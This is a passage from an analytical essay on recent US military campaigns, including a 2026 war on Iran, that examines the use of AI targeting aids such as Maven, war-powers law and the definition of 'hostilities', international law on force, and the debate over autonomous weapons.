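The first strikes, on 28 February 2026, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. Trump's aims ranged from destroying Iran's ballistic missile capabilities to ensuring that it could never have a nuclear weapon (Sullivan, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, 2026). He also wanted different leaders, but Iran's clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba, whom Trump had called unacceptable in an interview (Axios, *Trump says he must be involved in picking Iran's next leader*, 2026).

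The military damage to Iran was severe. According to The Washington Institute's *The Middle East Power Paradox*, US Central Command claims to have destroyed more than 85 per cent of the facilities that produced missiles and drones and 70 per cent of the missile launch infrastructure, and to have sunk most of the navy. Existing missiles were harder to destroy. About a month into the war, American sources told Reuters that a third of the missile arsenal was gone and another third probably damaged, destroyed or buried. Iran had started with between 2,500 and 6,000 missiles, so the remaining third would be roughly 800 to 2,000, less any that Iran had fired.

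American troops died in this campaign, unlike in the earlier ones. At least seven had been killed and about 140 wounded by 11 March, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. An Iranian drone killed some of them at their position in Kuwait. In April an F-15 went down deep inside Iran, and American forces rescued both crew members. Trump explained at a press conference that armies seldom attempt such rescues because "you send in 200 men to pick up one", according to a transcript from Senate Democrats.

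In the early days, Iran fired more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. By 10 March its missile attacks had fallen by 90 per cent and its drone attacks by 83 per cent, according to the Pentagon. But Iran needed far fewer weapons to frighten shipowners. It closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil passed, and caused a global fuel crisis.

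The war also hurt Trump politically at home. The Pentagon put its spending on the war at $48.3 billion by November. That month the Republicans lost control of Congress, and many observers blamed the defeat partly on the war and the high prices it caused. Voters were reacting to prices as well as to casualties, and removing crews from aircraft would not have lowered prices.

According to *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026), American officials underestimated Iran's willingness to close the Strait of Hormuz. Two officials familiar with the planning said that warships stationed there from the outset could probably have kept it open. For decades, the US military had identified the strait as the main risk of a war with Iran. American leaders expected low losses partly because they had not counted a danger that their own armed forces had foreseen.

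The two countries agreed a ceasefire on 8 April. Talks in Islamabad failed, and the United States began a naval blockade of Iran on 13 April. By early May, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Trump was considering a raid to seize Iran's highly enriched uranium. The uranium at the centre of the dispute was still in Iran after more than a month of bombing, and seizing it would have required ground troops.

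On 17 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war and lift their restrictions on shipping. In early July, after attacks on tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, American forces hit more than 80 targets in Iran, and Iran struck American sites in return (Ben Ari (2026), in *US mulls return of naval blockade as Iran continues strikes in Hormuz*). The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. In late August the Associated Press still saw no way out of the war, despite Trump's repeated claims that he had won or nearly had a deal, according to Scripps News' *After six months of war in Iran* (2026).

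In late November, talks remained stalled. The two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start, and an Iranian attack on Bahrain injured two people. According to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*, tankers were still coming under attack in the strait on 4 December, and Iran's top security official said that the country's seven conditions for reopening the waterway were not negotiable. Iran's demands include an end to sanctions, an end to the blockade and American compliance with the June memorandum.

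Trump argues that he needs neither new attacks nor a deal because the blockade is choking Iran's economy, but he has also said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes. American forces have redirected at least 163 vessels to enforce the blockade. In recent months they have also guided more than 4,000 commercial ships carrying two billion barrels of oil out through the strait. That is about 100 days of normal traffic if the strait carried 20 million barrels a day before the war, so Iran's closure is far from complete.

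Iran's government points out that it has survived and that the war has hurt its opponents. *Iran turns Strait of Hormuz into Washington's biggest dilemma* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, cites high energy prices and the Republicans' defeat as evidence, and calls the strait Iran's most significant lever. Shuker and Milburn largely agreed in July, when they wrote that Iran was dictating the terms of the peace. Five months later, Iran still had not obtained its terms, its forces were badly damaged and the blockade was back.

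American forces have achieved many of the military goals Trump set, but neither government has achieved its political aims. Iran has neither accepted American terms nor won relief from sanctions. Reopening the strait has become one of Washington's main aims, but it would only restore the prewar situation.

### What AI and drones did

AI had no documented part in choosing targets in Kosovo or Libya. A Central Command official said in 2024 that computer vision had helped to locate rocket launchers in Yemen, but there is no clear public account of its use in the 2025 campaign. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites reports that the military used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through Palantir's software in the raid on Caracas, but the reports do not establish what Claude did.

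The record is much clearer for Iran. The Maven Smart System, also built by Palantir, combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data on one map. AI models mark possible targets in the images. When an operator selects one, the software suggests which aircraft or other weapon could strike it, accounting for distance, fuel and time. The operator can then order the strike from the same screen. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could also use Claude with Maven to list targets by type, rank them by importance and produce new lists from damage reports within minutes.

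Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. The comparison probably exaggerates AI's contribution, because planners had weeks to prepare the first day's targets and the attack also depended on a huge number of aircraft and missiles. Maven may matter more for sustaining a campaign. In military exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. If this holds in combat, AI can already remove much of the analyst shortage that limited earlier drone campaigns, even with people approving every strike.

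Finding more targets did not bring the war closer to a political result. On 11 March, when American forces had hit about 5,500 targets, Trump said there was "practically nothing left to target". By early April they had hit at least 7,500 more. To Vima reported that Trump was using the number of targets destroyed as a key measure of success. Zenko found that limited strikes succeed militarily far more often than politically, so that number is a poor guide.

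Maven is a targeting aid, and using it to direct a weapon does not make that weapon autonomous. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. But they may not be able to check each target carefully. On 28 February an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military base, and intelligence maps did not show that its use had changed.

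Defense One (2026) treats the strike on the school as evidence that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can verify it. Officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and Klare considers AI's role unclear. Both explanations could be true, since a slower process might have caught the outdated map. But the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy shows that people can make much the same mistake without AI and with far fewer targets to check.

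Remotely piloted drones played a secondary role in these campaigns. They searched for targets in Kosovo, made a small share of the strikes in Libya and were easy for the Houthis to shoot down. The US first used LUCAS, a one-way attack drone, in combat in the war on Iran. Amir Husain writes in Fortune (2026) that the US military is using autonomous drones that must operate without human guidance when an enemy jams their signals. He does not identify a strike in which such a drone chose its own target. A drone that flies itself to coordinates chosen by a person is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here.

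There is no clear public evidence that the attacking side used an offensive autonomous weapon in any of the five campaigns. Sea mines come closest, since they, like landmines, fit the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon, but it was Iran, the weaker side, that tried to lay them. American forces destroyed two of Iran's mine-laying sea drones between 29 November and 3 December. Iran says ships hit its mines every day, while the United States says the strait is free of them.

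### Removing a leader and changing a regime

Only Libya's regime fell along with its leader, and rebels, not the intervening forces, captured the capital. In Venezuela and Iran, the United States and its ally removed the leader within hours, but the ruling system stayed. Pires Alves, in *Regime change in Venezuela*, questions whether the transformation that many expected after Maduro's capture ever began. In Yugoslavia, Milošević stayed in office after losing the war, and domestic opponents removed him more than a year later.

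Maduro's successor gave Washington much of what it wanted, and Khamenei's did not. Several differences may explain this. Rodríguez could keep the government in power by conceding oil and releasing prisoners, while Trump demanded a say in who would rule Iran, which its new leader could hardly grant. The United States could cut off Venezuela's main source of income, and Venezuela had no equivalent of the Strait of Hormuz to use in response. Iran had also spent two decades preparing for an attack on its leaders. Shuker and Milburn describe a "mosaic defence", formalised in 2005, under which scattered commanders could keep fighting without orders from the top.

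Such a system helps a state survive the killing of its leaders, but it may also leave nobody able to guarantee a ceasefire. This could have contributed to the attacks on shipping after the June memorandum, although there is no evidence that commanders carried them out without permission.

### Low losses and the decision to act

The attackers' deaths in combat were low or zero in every campaign, while the political results varied enormously.

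| Campaign | Length | Attackers' combat deaths | Political result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo | 78 days | None | Yugoslav forces left Kosovo | Long NATO deployment |
| Libya | 7 months | None | Regime overthrown | Civil war; four Americans killed in Benghazi |
| Yemen | 52 days | None | Houthis agreed to spare American ships | Attacks on other ships |
| Venezuela | 2½ hours | None | Leader captured; successor cooperates | No military retaliation; no election date |
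| Iran | Over 9 months, unresolved | At least 7 US troops dead by 11 March | Leader killed; no settlement | Attacks on Israel and Gulf states; strait closed |

Low expected losses seem to have mattered most in Kosovo and Libya, where leaders ruled out a ground war and Congress or allied governments would probably not have supported one. The Yemen messages are consistent with low expected losses mattering there too, but don't prove it. In Venezuela Trump accepted a serious risk. In Iran he sent crews over a country that could shoot them down and left about 50,000 troops within reach of its missiles. These two decisions were the boldest and also the riskiest for Americans. If low risk were the main cause of intervention, we would expect the opposite.

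Ground forces help explain the results, which is consistent with Pape's work on air power. In Kosovo and Libya, local rebels were fighting the government, and in Venezuela, American soldiers seized Maduro. Where the United States relied almost entirely on strikes, it got a narrow truce in Yemen and an unresolved war in Iran. But these opponents also differed in their wealth, allies, geography and ability to retaliate, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of these factors.

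The effect of the weapons is just as hard to separate from that of the people who decided to use them. Trump ordered the last three campaigns within a year. His attitude to risk may explain them better than any change in technology, since the United States had already possessed guided bombs, armed drones and special forces for decades.

Because all five campaigns took place, they also can't show how often governments declined to use low-risk options. In 2013 Obama had ships ready to fire cruise missiles at Syria after a chemical attack killed hundreds of civilians, but he asked Congress for approval first and never gave the order. In January 2026, less than two weeks after the raid on Caracas, Trump was widely expected to bomb Iran. He held back partly because other countries urged him to and partly because the ships and troops he needed had moved to the Caribbean, according to The Philadelphia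 Inquirer's *In Iran crisis, Trump confronted limits of U.S. military power* (2026).

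## Legal opinions and state practice on the use of force

In 2011, Obama bombed Libya for months without a vote in Congress. His lawyers defended this partly by pointing out how little danger Americans were in. He did wait for Congress over Syria in 2013.

Having to ask legislators is one of the burdens of using force. If low risk removes the duty to ask, remote weapons reduce an attacker's burden in two ways, by protecting soldiers and by sparing the president a vote he might lose. Suppose an operation has an even chance of success (q = 0.5), winning a vote would add 2 to the total burden C in time and political favours, and the other burdens come to 1. The threshold C/q is then 6 if the president has to hold the vote and 2 if he doesn't.

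### What counts as hostilities

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in 1973. A president who sends American forces into *hostilities* without approval must report to Congress within 48 hours and stop after 60 days unless Congress authorises the operation. When the 60-day limit applies, a president needs a majority in both houses to go on fighting. Otherwise, his opponents have to pass a law to stop him, which takes two-thirds of both houses if he vetoes it. The Resolution originally let simple majorities in both houses order forces home without the president's signature, but that route has been widely regarded as unconstitutional since a Supreme Court decision in 1983.

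Congress left "hostilities" undefined in the War Powers Resolution. The House committee behind the Resolution preferred the word to "armed conflict" because it was somewhat broader, and meant it to include a confrontation "in which no shots have been fired". But Senator Jacob Javits, one of the main sponsors, accepted that the term was vague and expected the president to decide when it applied. Koh (2011), then the State Department's legal adviser, reminded the Senate of Javits's position in *Libya and War Powers*.

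In 1975 one of Koh's predecessors, Monroe Leigh, and the Pentagon's general counsel, Martin Hoffmann, told Congress that the executive branch took hostilities to mean that American units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". An exchange needs two sides, so bombing people who cannot shoot back arguably doesn't qualify. Leigh and Hoffmann were answering questions about the evacuations of Saigon and Phnom Penh and the rescue of a captured merchant ship, and had no reason to think about one-sided bombing. Still, they made danger to Americans part of the definition decades before armed drones existed.

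Presidents have also avoided the deadline when Americans were dying, so low risk to troops is not the only basis for avoiding it. In 1983 the Reagan administration denied that its marines in Lebanon were in hostilities, although attacks had killed four of them and wounded several dozen.

The War Powers Resolution's 60-day deadline passed on 20 May 2011 with the bombing of Libya still under way. In June Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, gave the Senate four reasons why the operation did not amount to "hostilities" and the deadline therefore did not apply. American forces were only supporting a NATO mission to protect civilians under a UN resolution. They had suffered no casualties and were not exchanging fire with anyone. Escalation was unlikely without ground troops. American strikes were few, and most either hit air defences or were carried out by Predator drones against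 particular targets. Koh stressed that he might have reached a different conclusion if any of these factors had been missing.

Koh also argued that the Congress of 1973 was concerned mainly with the safety of American forces and with wars they could not easily leave, but this is only part of the history. According to Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*, Nixon's bombing of Cambodia helped win support for the law, and Congress was trying to end that bombing that year.

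Obama adopted Koh's position over the objections of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose advice normally binds the executive branch. Senator John Kerry, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, agreed with the administration and said, "No American is being shot at," but his committee approved a text that classed the Libyan operations, including precision strikes by drones, as hostilities. A column in The Patriot Post (2011) warned that Obama's argument would exempt much modern use of force from Congress's control "in an era of increasingly automated and long-distance military action".

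The executive branch had handled the same problem differently in Kosovo. When the bombing of Yugoslavia passed its sixtieth day in 1999, government lawyers relied on Congress's vote to fund the campaign. They titled their opinion "Authorization for Continuing Hostilities in Kosovo", so they did not dispute that the air war counted as hostilities, even though no American died in combat.

### The boat strikes

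On 2 September 2025 the United States began destroying boats that it said were carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later also in the Pacific. This is a marginal case of intervention because the boats were at sea rather than on another state's territory. But it is the clearest case so far of a government arguing that a legal limit on force does not apply because its own forces are safe.

The White House reported the first strike to Congress on 4 September, which started the 60-day clock. By 2 November American forces had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people. By then, a day before the deadline, the head of the OLC had reportedly told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. An unnamed senior official told the Washington Post that the law applied only to "placing U.S. service-members in harm's way". Drones launched from ships were carrying out most of the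 strikes, from too far away for anyone on the boats to hurt an American.

This argument relies on much less than Koh's did. There was no UN resolution and no allied mission to support, and American forces were doing all of the bombing. The argument rests mainly on the distance between the drones' operators and their targets. An argument that depends on distance alone covers far more operations than Koh's, which had four conditions, and would include almost any drone campaign against a weak opponent.

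Rios, Schmitz and Stiles (2026), in *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*, counted at least 249 people killed and 81 vessels destroyed in the strikes by 1 December 2026. About three-quarters of the dead were killed after the 60 days had passed. Ceder (2026) reported in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* that one strike on 30 November killed six people.

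Critics reply that earlier presidents reported stand-off strikes as hostilities even when Americans were in almost no danger. President Clinton did so after firing cruise missiles at Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, Obama after strikes on Houthi radar sites in 2016, and Trump after his attacks on Syria in 2017 and 2018. The Justice Department's opinion on the 2018 attack, which the Office of Legal Counsel released in *OLC Interim Response with Enclosures to FOIA Request FY23 016* (2024), refers to the planned missile strikes as "anticipated hostilities". These precedents are good evidence of how government lawyers used the word, but weaker evidence that presidents accepted the 60-day deadline, because each attack ended long before then and reporting it did little to constrain the president.

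Congress has also read "hostilities" broadly. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, cites a 2019 resolution that counted refuelling other countries' aircraft over Yemen as hostilities, and a 2020 resolution that did the same for the drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. Congress passed both resolutions, but Trump vetoed them and neither became law.

The administration's position is also hard to reconcile with its claim to be in an armed conflict with the drug gangs. It needs an armed conflict to justify killing suspects instead of arresting them, but it denies that there are hostilities so that it can continue the killing without a vote in Congress. The 1973 committee chose "hostilities" because it was broader than "armed conflict". Techdirt's *Trump OLC On Boat Strikes* (2025) complained that under this reasoning the government becomes freer to kill people as they become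 less of a threat.

Senior military and civilian lawyers had questioned the plan for the strikes, and in the summer of 2025 the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) wrote a classified opinion that promised legal immunity to personnel who took part, according to The Intercept (2025). Some officers might have hesitated without that promise, though nobody outside the government can tell how many.

*Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) reports the Pentagon's claim that the strikes killed no civilians. That claim depends on classifying everyone aboard as a fighter, and the weapons' accuracy does not justify that classification.

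### Casualties in the Venezuela memo

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) has developed a test for operations that a president may order without congressional authorization. Under the OLC's *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011), the operation must serve an important national interest, and its expected "nature, scope, and duration" must fall short of a war. Such a war typically involves, in the opinion's words, "exposure of U.S. military personnel to significant risk over a substantial period". An earlier opinion, on Haiti in 1994, also considered the casualties that American forces might inflict.

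Under this test, using aircraft is easier to justify than sending soldiers. The lawyers called a ground deployment "essentially different" and "more problematic" because more Americans might die and because troops are harder to withdraw. Congress can stop paying for an air campaign at any time, but once troops are on the ground, legislators may feel they have to support them. Even so, the OLC approved sending up to 20,000 troops to Haiti and about 20,000 to Bosnia without a vote, because it expected little resistance. Executive Functions' *Does It Matter That the Administration Prepared a Legal Opinion on Venezuela?* describes the precedents as making approval "fairly easy" when there are no ground troops and no long engagement in which Americans could die.

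In a memo of 23 December 2025, eleven days before the raid to seize Nicolás Maduro, the OLC acknowledged that the plan involved "boots on the ground", the type of force most likely to need approval from Congress. The plan also involved bombing to prepare the way for the troops. Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers* points out that the OLC had excused the Haiti deployment partly because no bombardment would come before the troops, and the Libyan bombing partly because no troops would come after it. In 2011 the OLC had also relied on Obama's assurance that regime change was not the aim of the bombing, but in 2025 it called regime change an "inevitable" result.

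The lawyers expected serious danger, noting as many as 75 anti-aircraft sites along the approach route. But they thought that even losing the whole strike force would not amount to the sustained casualties of a war, citing for comparison the 40,934 casualties the United States suffered in Vietnam. By that standard, hardly any raid could count as a war, because a raid puts too few people at risk.

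They also used the danger in Venezuela as a reason for sending soldiers. The memo, as quoted by Newsday, says the "expected armed resistance supports the need for military forces" to protect the officers making the arrest. For the boat strikes, the argument was that Congress did not have to vote because of the lack of danger.

The hardest question for the lawyers was whether the raid could grow into a war, either through heavy American losses or through unrest in Venezuela. They set the question aside because officials had assured them there was no contingency plan for either. In 2018, by contrast, the OLC had counted the military's measures to limit casualties and escalation in favour of the strikes on Syria. Just Security warns that the newer reasoning gives officials an incentive not to plan for such risks.

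The OLC's lawyers concluded that the president could reasonably make the determinations needed to justify the raid, but they did not decide for themselves that it was legal. That left the judgement to the president, who wanted to order it. Just Security's *Congress, the President, and the Use of Military Force in Venezuela* argues that the operation failed even the OLC's own test, since it attacked a state, aimed to remove its ruler and could easily have escalated. *Military Action and Venezuela*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, argues instead that capturing one man without leaving troops in the country was law enforcement, not an act of war.

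In the memo, the OLC approved a dangerous ground raid under much the same test it had used for an air campaign. This is evidence against the idea that presidents have bypassed Congress mainly because their weapons put few US troops at risk. Low risk makes such an opinion easier to write, but the OLC did not require it. The published record may make the lawyers look more permissive than they are, because they generally publish opinions that approve an operation and not advice that stopped one.

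### Congress and the courts

Congress came close to restricting the president over Venezuela but never did so.

| Date | Chamber | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Senate | Further attacks on Iran | Rejected, 47–53 |
| 17 December 2025 | House | Attacks on Venezuela | Rejected, 211–213 |
| 14 January 2026 | Senate | Attacks on Venezuela | Dismissed, 51–50 |
| 22 January 2026 | House | Forces in Venezuela | Rejected on a tied vote |

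*Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (Ruhl, 2026) describes the vote on Iran as following party lines almost exactly. Republicans were more divided over Venezuela. Three of them sponsored the December measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Blocks Limits on Strikes Against Venezuela for Second Time* (2025). The January vote, reported in Associated Press' *House Republicans barely defeat war powers resolution to check Trump's military actions* (2026), was a tie, so one more vote would have passed the resolution. Trump could still have vetoed any binding measure, and none of these votes came near the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

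Five Republican senators joined the Democrats to advance the resolution a week before the January vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that two of them changed sides under intense pressure from Trump, leaving Vice-president Vance to break the tie. One of the two, Todd Young, cited a promise from Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Rubio wrote that the administration would seek authorisation before introducing forces into "hostilities in major military operations in Venezuela", according to NOTUS. The promise does not define "hostilities" or "major military operations", so an administration that does not count drone strikes as hostilities could bomb Venezuela without breaking it.

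The dispute over the word "hostilities" also gave Republican leaders a way to avoid a vote on the substance. John Thune, the majority leader, argued that the measure should not come to the floor because the United States was not currently engaged in hostilities in or against Venezuela (The American Legion, 2026). Tim Kaine, a lead sponsor, answered that the navy was still off the coast and the boat strikes were continuing. Because the Resolution's fast-track procedure applies only to hostilities, a short operation can end before Congress can vote on it.

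Democrats introduced another measure against the boat strikes in September 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce War Powers Resolution*, 2026). Melissa Bert, a retired Coast Guard admiral, suggests that Congress could instead use the annual defence bill to end the strikes (*Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea*, 2026). A president finds it harder to veto a law that pays for the armed forces. The Democrats' victory in the November elections makes such a measure more likely to pass from January 2027.

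No court has enforced the 60-day limit. Judges have usually dismissed lawsuits over it as disputes for Congress and the president to settle. In January 2026, relatives of Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, two Trinidadians killed in an October 2025 strike, brought the first federal lawsuit over the campaign (Johnson 2026, *Families of killed men file first U.S. federal lawsuit*). The government asked the court to dismiss the suit for lack of jurisdiction and did not argue that the killings were lawful, according to The Center Square's *U.S. seeks dismissal of lawsuit over deadly boat strikes*.

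Judges have been more willing to challenge the secrecy. On 30 September 2026, Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in New York, found that the Pentagon had treated the secret OLC opinion on the boat strikes as its "effective law and policy", according to *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026) by the ACLU, one of the plaintiffs. He rejected two of the privileges the government had claimed and gave it two weeks to hand him the opinion so that he could decide whether to release it (Klasfeld (2026), *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo*). In late October he ordered officials to tell him who had seen it (Ramirez (2026), *U.S. Judge Demands Identification of Those with Access to Military Strike Justification*). Publication would let Congress and the public judge the argument, but it would not stop the strikes.

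### The Charter, self-defence and foreign leaders

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other. The exceptions are authorisation by the Security Council and self-defence against an armed attack. A strike also doesn't violate the ban if the host government genuinely consents to it. These rules don't depend on how much danger the attacker faces, and the target of an unlawful strike has the same right to defend itself whether or not the aircraft has a crew. The OLC acknowledged in its memo that Venezuela had that right.

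US government lawyers do not treat the UN Charter as binding on the president. In 1989 the OLC, then under William Barr, concluded that a president could order abductions abroad even if they breached Article 2(4), because treaties of this kind did not legally bind the political branches. A Church of the Brethren legal commentary that quotes the opinion calls this a bold claim. The Venezuela memo cites the opinion extensively, according to CNN, and reaches no conclusion on international law. Just Security objects that the Senate consented to the Charter and that the Constitution requires the president to execute the law faithfully.

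Precision matters to self-defence because a defensive response has to be necessary and proportionate. Killing one militant commander is easier to justify than invading the country he lives in. But a government must still justify using force in a state that has not attacked it. For this the United States relies on the *unwilling or unable* doctrine, which holds that a state under attack from an armed group may strike the group abroad if the host government will not or cannot stop it. About ten states had openly endorsed the doctrine by 2016, while others reject it as a licence to violate their sovereignty. Weak states are the most likely to be "unable", so the states least able to resist an intervention militarily also have the least legal protection from it.

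Bloomberg Government's *Trump OLC’s Punt on the Global Legal Case for Venezuela Matters* argues that the doctrine would have to stretch only a little further to cover Maduro's seizure, given intelligence that he backed groups shipping lethal drugs to the United States. But self-defence requires an armed attack, and drug smuggling is not one under any usual reading. The memo's own facts also support the argument only weakly. The lawyers described the intelligence on Maduro's ties to the groups as "somewhat contradictory", and commanders had not told them that he posed a direct or imminent threat to American forces.

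Governments have also generally held that they should not assassinate one another's leaders. US executive orders have banned assassination since 1976 but do not define it. Government lawyers have long maintained that the ban does not cover killing an enemy commander in wartime. The Venezuela memo follows this distinction, concluding that the United States probably could not target Maduro with a lethal strike outside an armed conflict.

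Israel killed Ali Khamenei in the opening strikes on Iran. He was commander-in-chief of Iran's armed forces, so he was arguably a lawful target once the war had begun. If the strike that starts a war can also kill the leader, the ban on assassination protects him only as far as the UN Charter's ban on starting the war does. In earlier wars, leaders had time to hide after the first shots before anyone tried to kill them, but precise weapons and better surveillance can take that time away.

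### Whether practice is changing the norm

The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that armed forces, as well as treaties and public debate, create norms, because developing, testing and using weapons in particular ways makes those ways seem normal. In air defence, one of their main examples, militaries automated more and more of the work over several decades. A brief chance to veto the machine's decisions came to count as human control before diplomats had discussed whether it was enough.

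Repeated strikes could change ideas about when to use force in a similar way. A drone strike in Somalia hardly makes news in Washington now, though the first ones were controversial. But the rules on going to war differ from habits inside an air defence unit because other governments watch what happens and can object. Customary law changes only if states accept a new practice as lawful. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it breaks it but defends its conduct by claiming an exception.

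By this standard, American practice has become more corrosive. After bombing Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence of Israel. Many lawyers found this unconvincing, but it did appeal to the UN Charter. Officials called the attack on Venezuela law enforcement, and the released memo contains no justification under international law. When the war on Iran began in February 2026, the administration had offered no legal argument, as Just Security noted at the time.

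Other states still invoke the rule against the use of force. Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Uruguay and Spain jointly rejected the attack on Venezuela, while Argentina's president welcomed it. Nearly all EU members called for respect for international law without saying that the United States had broken it. After the attack on Iran, Russia and China condemned the killing of Khamenei, and Spain rejected the war. Britain, France and Germany condemned Iran's retaliation and stressed that they had taken no part in the attack.

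These reactions don't show that governments have accepted a new rule. Governments were influenced by their alliances and their dislike of the targets at least as much as by the law, and a state that depends on American protection may stay silent about a breach it considers serious. Russia's appeals to the Charter have little credibility while it is fighting in Ukraine. For the threshold, however, it hardly matters why the objections were mild. After the attack on Venezuela in January drew little more than statements, the American president had less reason to fear the diplomatic consequences of attacking Iran in February.

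Little in the statements depended on how much danger the attackers had faced. Low risk has become a legal argument in Washington but not at the United Nations.

### The ethics of force short of war

The philosopher Michael Walzer has suggested that limited uses of force, such as no-fly zones and isolated air strikes, need their own moral rules because they lack the unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences of war. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun have developed this idea, which they call *jus ad vim*, the justice of force short of war. Under it, a government might be justified in destroying a weapons depot when it would not be justified in invading, but it would have to show that its strike was unlikely to escalate. That condition is hard to meet against a state that can retaliate, and leaders do not judge it neutrally, as the American misjudgement over the Strait of Hormuz illustrates.

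Others defend remote weapons as a duty to soldiers. Bradley Strawser argues that if a mission is just and a drone can do it equally well, a commander has no right to endanger a pilot. Because his argument assumes a just mission, it applies to the choice of weapon and gives no reason to start the operation.

Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu go further and defend the lower threshold. In their view, democracies too rarely intervene to stop mass killing because they will not risk their soldiers for foreigners. In 1994, six months after its losses in Mogadishu, the United States stayed out of Rwanda while militias killed hundreds of thousands of people. A weapon that removed the risk to soldiers could make such rescues politically possible. It might also let states intervene more carefully, since a drone's crew can take its time.

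This argument is strongest where fear of casualties was the real obstacle and strikes alone could have stopped the killing. Few cases meet both conditions. The Rwandan killers used machetes and small arms in villages and at roadblocks across the country, and stopping them would have taken troops. NATO's aircraft could not stop the expulsions from Kosovo. The advance on Benghazi in 2011 is the best example, because aircraft can destroy an armoured column on an open road. But the rescue turned into a campaign to overthrow a government, and years of disorder followed.

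The main objection is that a lower threshold makes it easier to fight for bad reasons as well as good ones. Low losses make it as easy to attack over a trade route, an election at home or a grudge as to carry out a rescue. Whether the change is good on balance depends on which interventions fear of casualties had been preventing. It would save lives if these were mostly rescues, but if they were mostly wars of choice over small stakes, more people would die, and most of them would be citizens of the weaker state, who have no vote in the decision to intervene.

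The legal philosopher Paul Kahn argues that soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who have done nothing wrong because each side threatens the other. When one side is out of danger, he says, that justification weakens and the killing begins to resemble policing, in which force is permissible only against people who are guilty or about to do harm. A defender of drones can answer that snipers and artillery crews also kill people who can't reach them, and that the target may still threaten somebody else, such as the Somali troops whom American drones protect. Neither answer does much to justify attacking the boats, because their crews threatened nobody with weapons and the Coast Guard had been stopping and searching such boats for decades.

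### The Geneva talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and some mines, through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol. In November 2026 the treaty's review conference extended work on an instrument to 2028 but gave the negotiators no mandate to conclude a treaty.

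Most of the drafts would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. They would regulate the rest by limiting what kinds of target they can attack and where and for how long they can operate, and by requiring some form of human judgement or control. The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

None of these provisions limits the decision to intervene. They belong to the law on how to fight, which applies equally to an aggressor and its victim. A state that attacked a neighbour without justification would comply with all of them if its weapons hit only military targets and were under proper control. A General Assembly resolution of December 2023 does list a lower threshold for conflict among the dangers of autonomous weapons, but only in its preamble, which creates no obligations.

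Some of the proposed limits would still affect intervention indirectly. A ban on targeting people would prevent a state from using autonomous machines in place of infantry to hold a hostile town. Requiring a person to judge each attack would keep the staffing limit that drone campaigns already face. But an agreed standard would also let an intervening government describe its weapons as lawful, which could make their use less controversial. The rules would not cover remotely piloted drones.

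The National Security Powers Act, a bill that senators from both parties introduced in 2021, would regulate the decision to use force. It would define hostilities as any use of lethal force by or against American forces, including remotely. Under that definition, the boat strikes would have needed a vote in Congress by November 2025. Congress has not passed the bill, and it would bind only the United States.

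## What autonomy adds to remote precision

Autonomy can save few of the attacker's people in air strikes, because remotely piloted drones have already brought their deaths close to zero, but it could save many in raids and occupations. It also changes how many strikes a government can carry out at once, how much each one costs and how many people have to take part.

| Cost or limit | Remotely piloted drone | Autonomous weapon |
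|---|---|---|
| Attacker's deaths in air strikes | Near zero | Near zero |
| Attacker's deaths in raids and occupations | Soldiers still do most of the work | Much lower, if machines could do the work |
| Staff | Two-person crews in shifts, plus analysts and mechanics | No crews, and fewer mechanics if the weapon is expendable |
| Jamming | Can cut the link to the crew | No link to cut |
| Bases | Runway within range | None nearby if the weapon flies far and does not return |
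| Wrongly chosen targets | Crew can keep watching and call off the strike | Nobody can call it off without a link |

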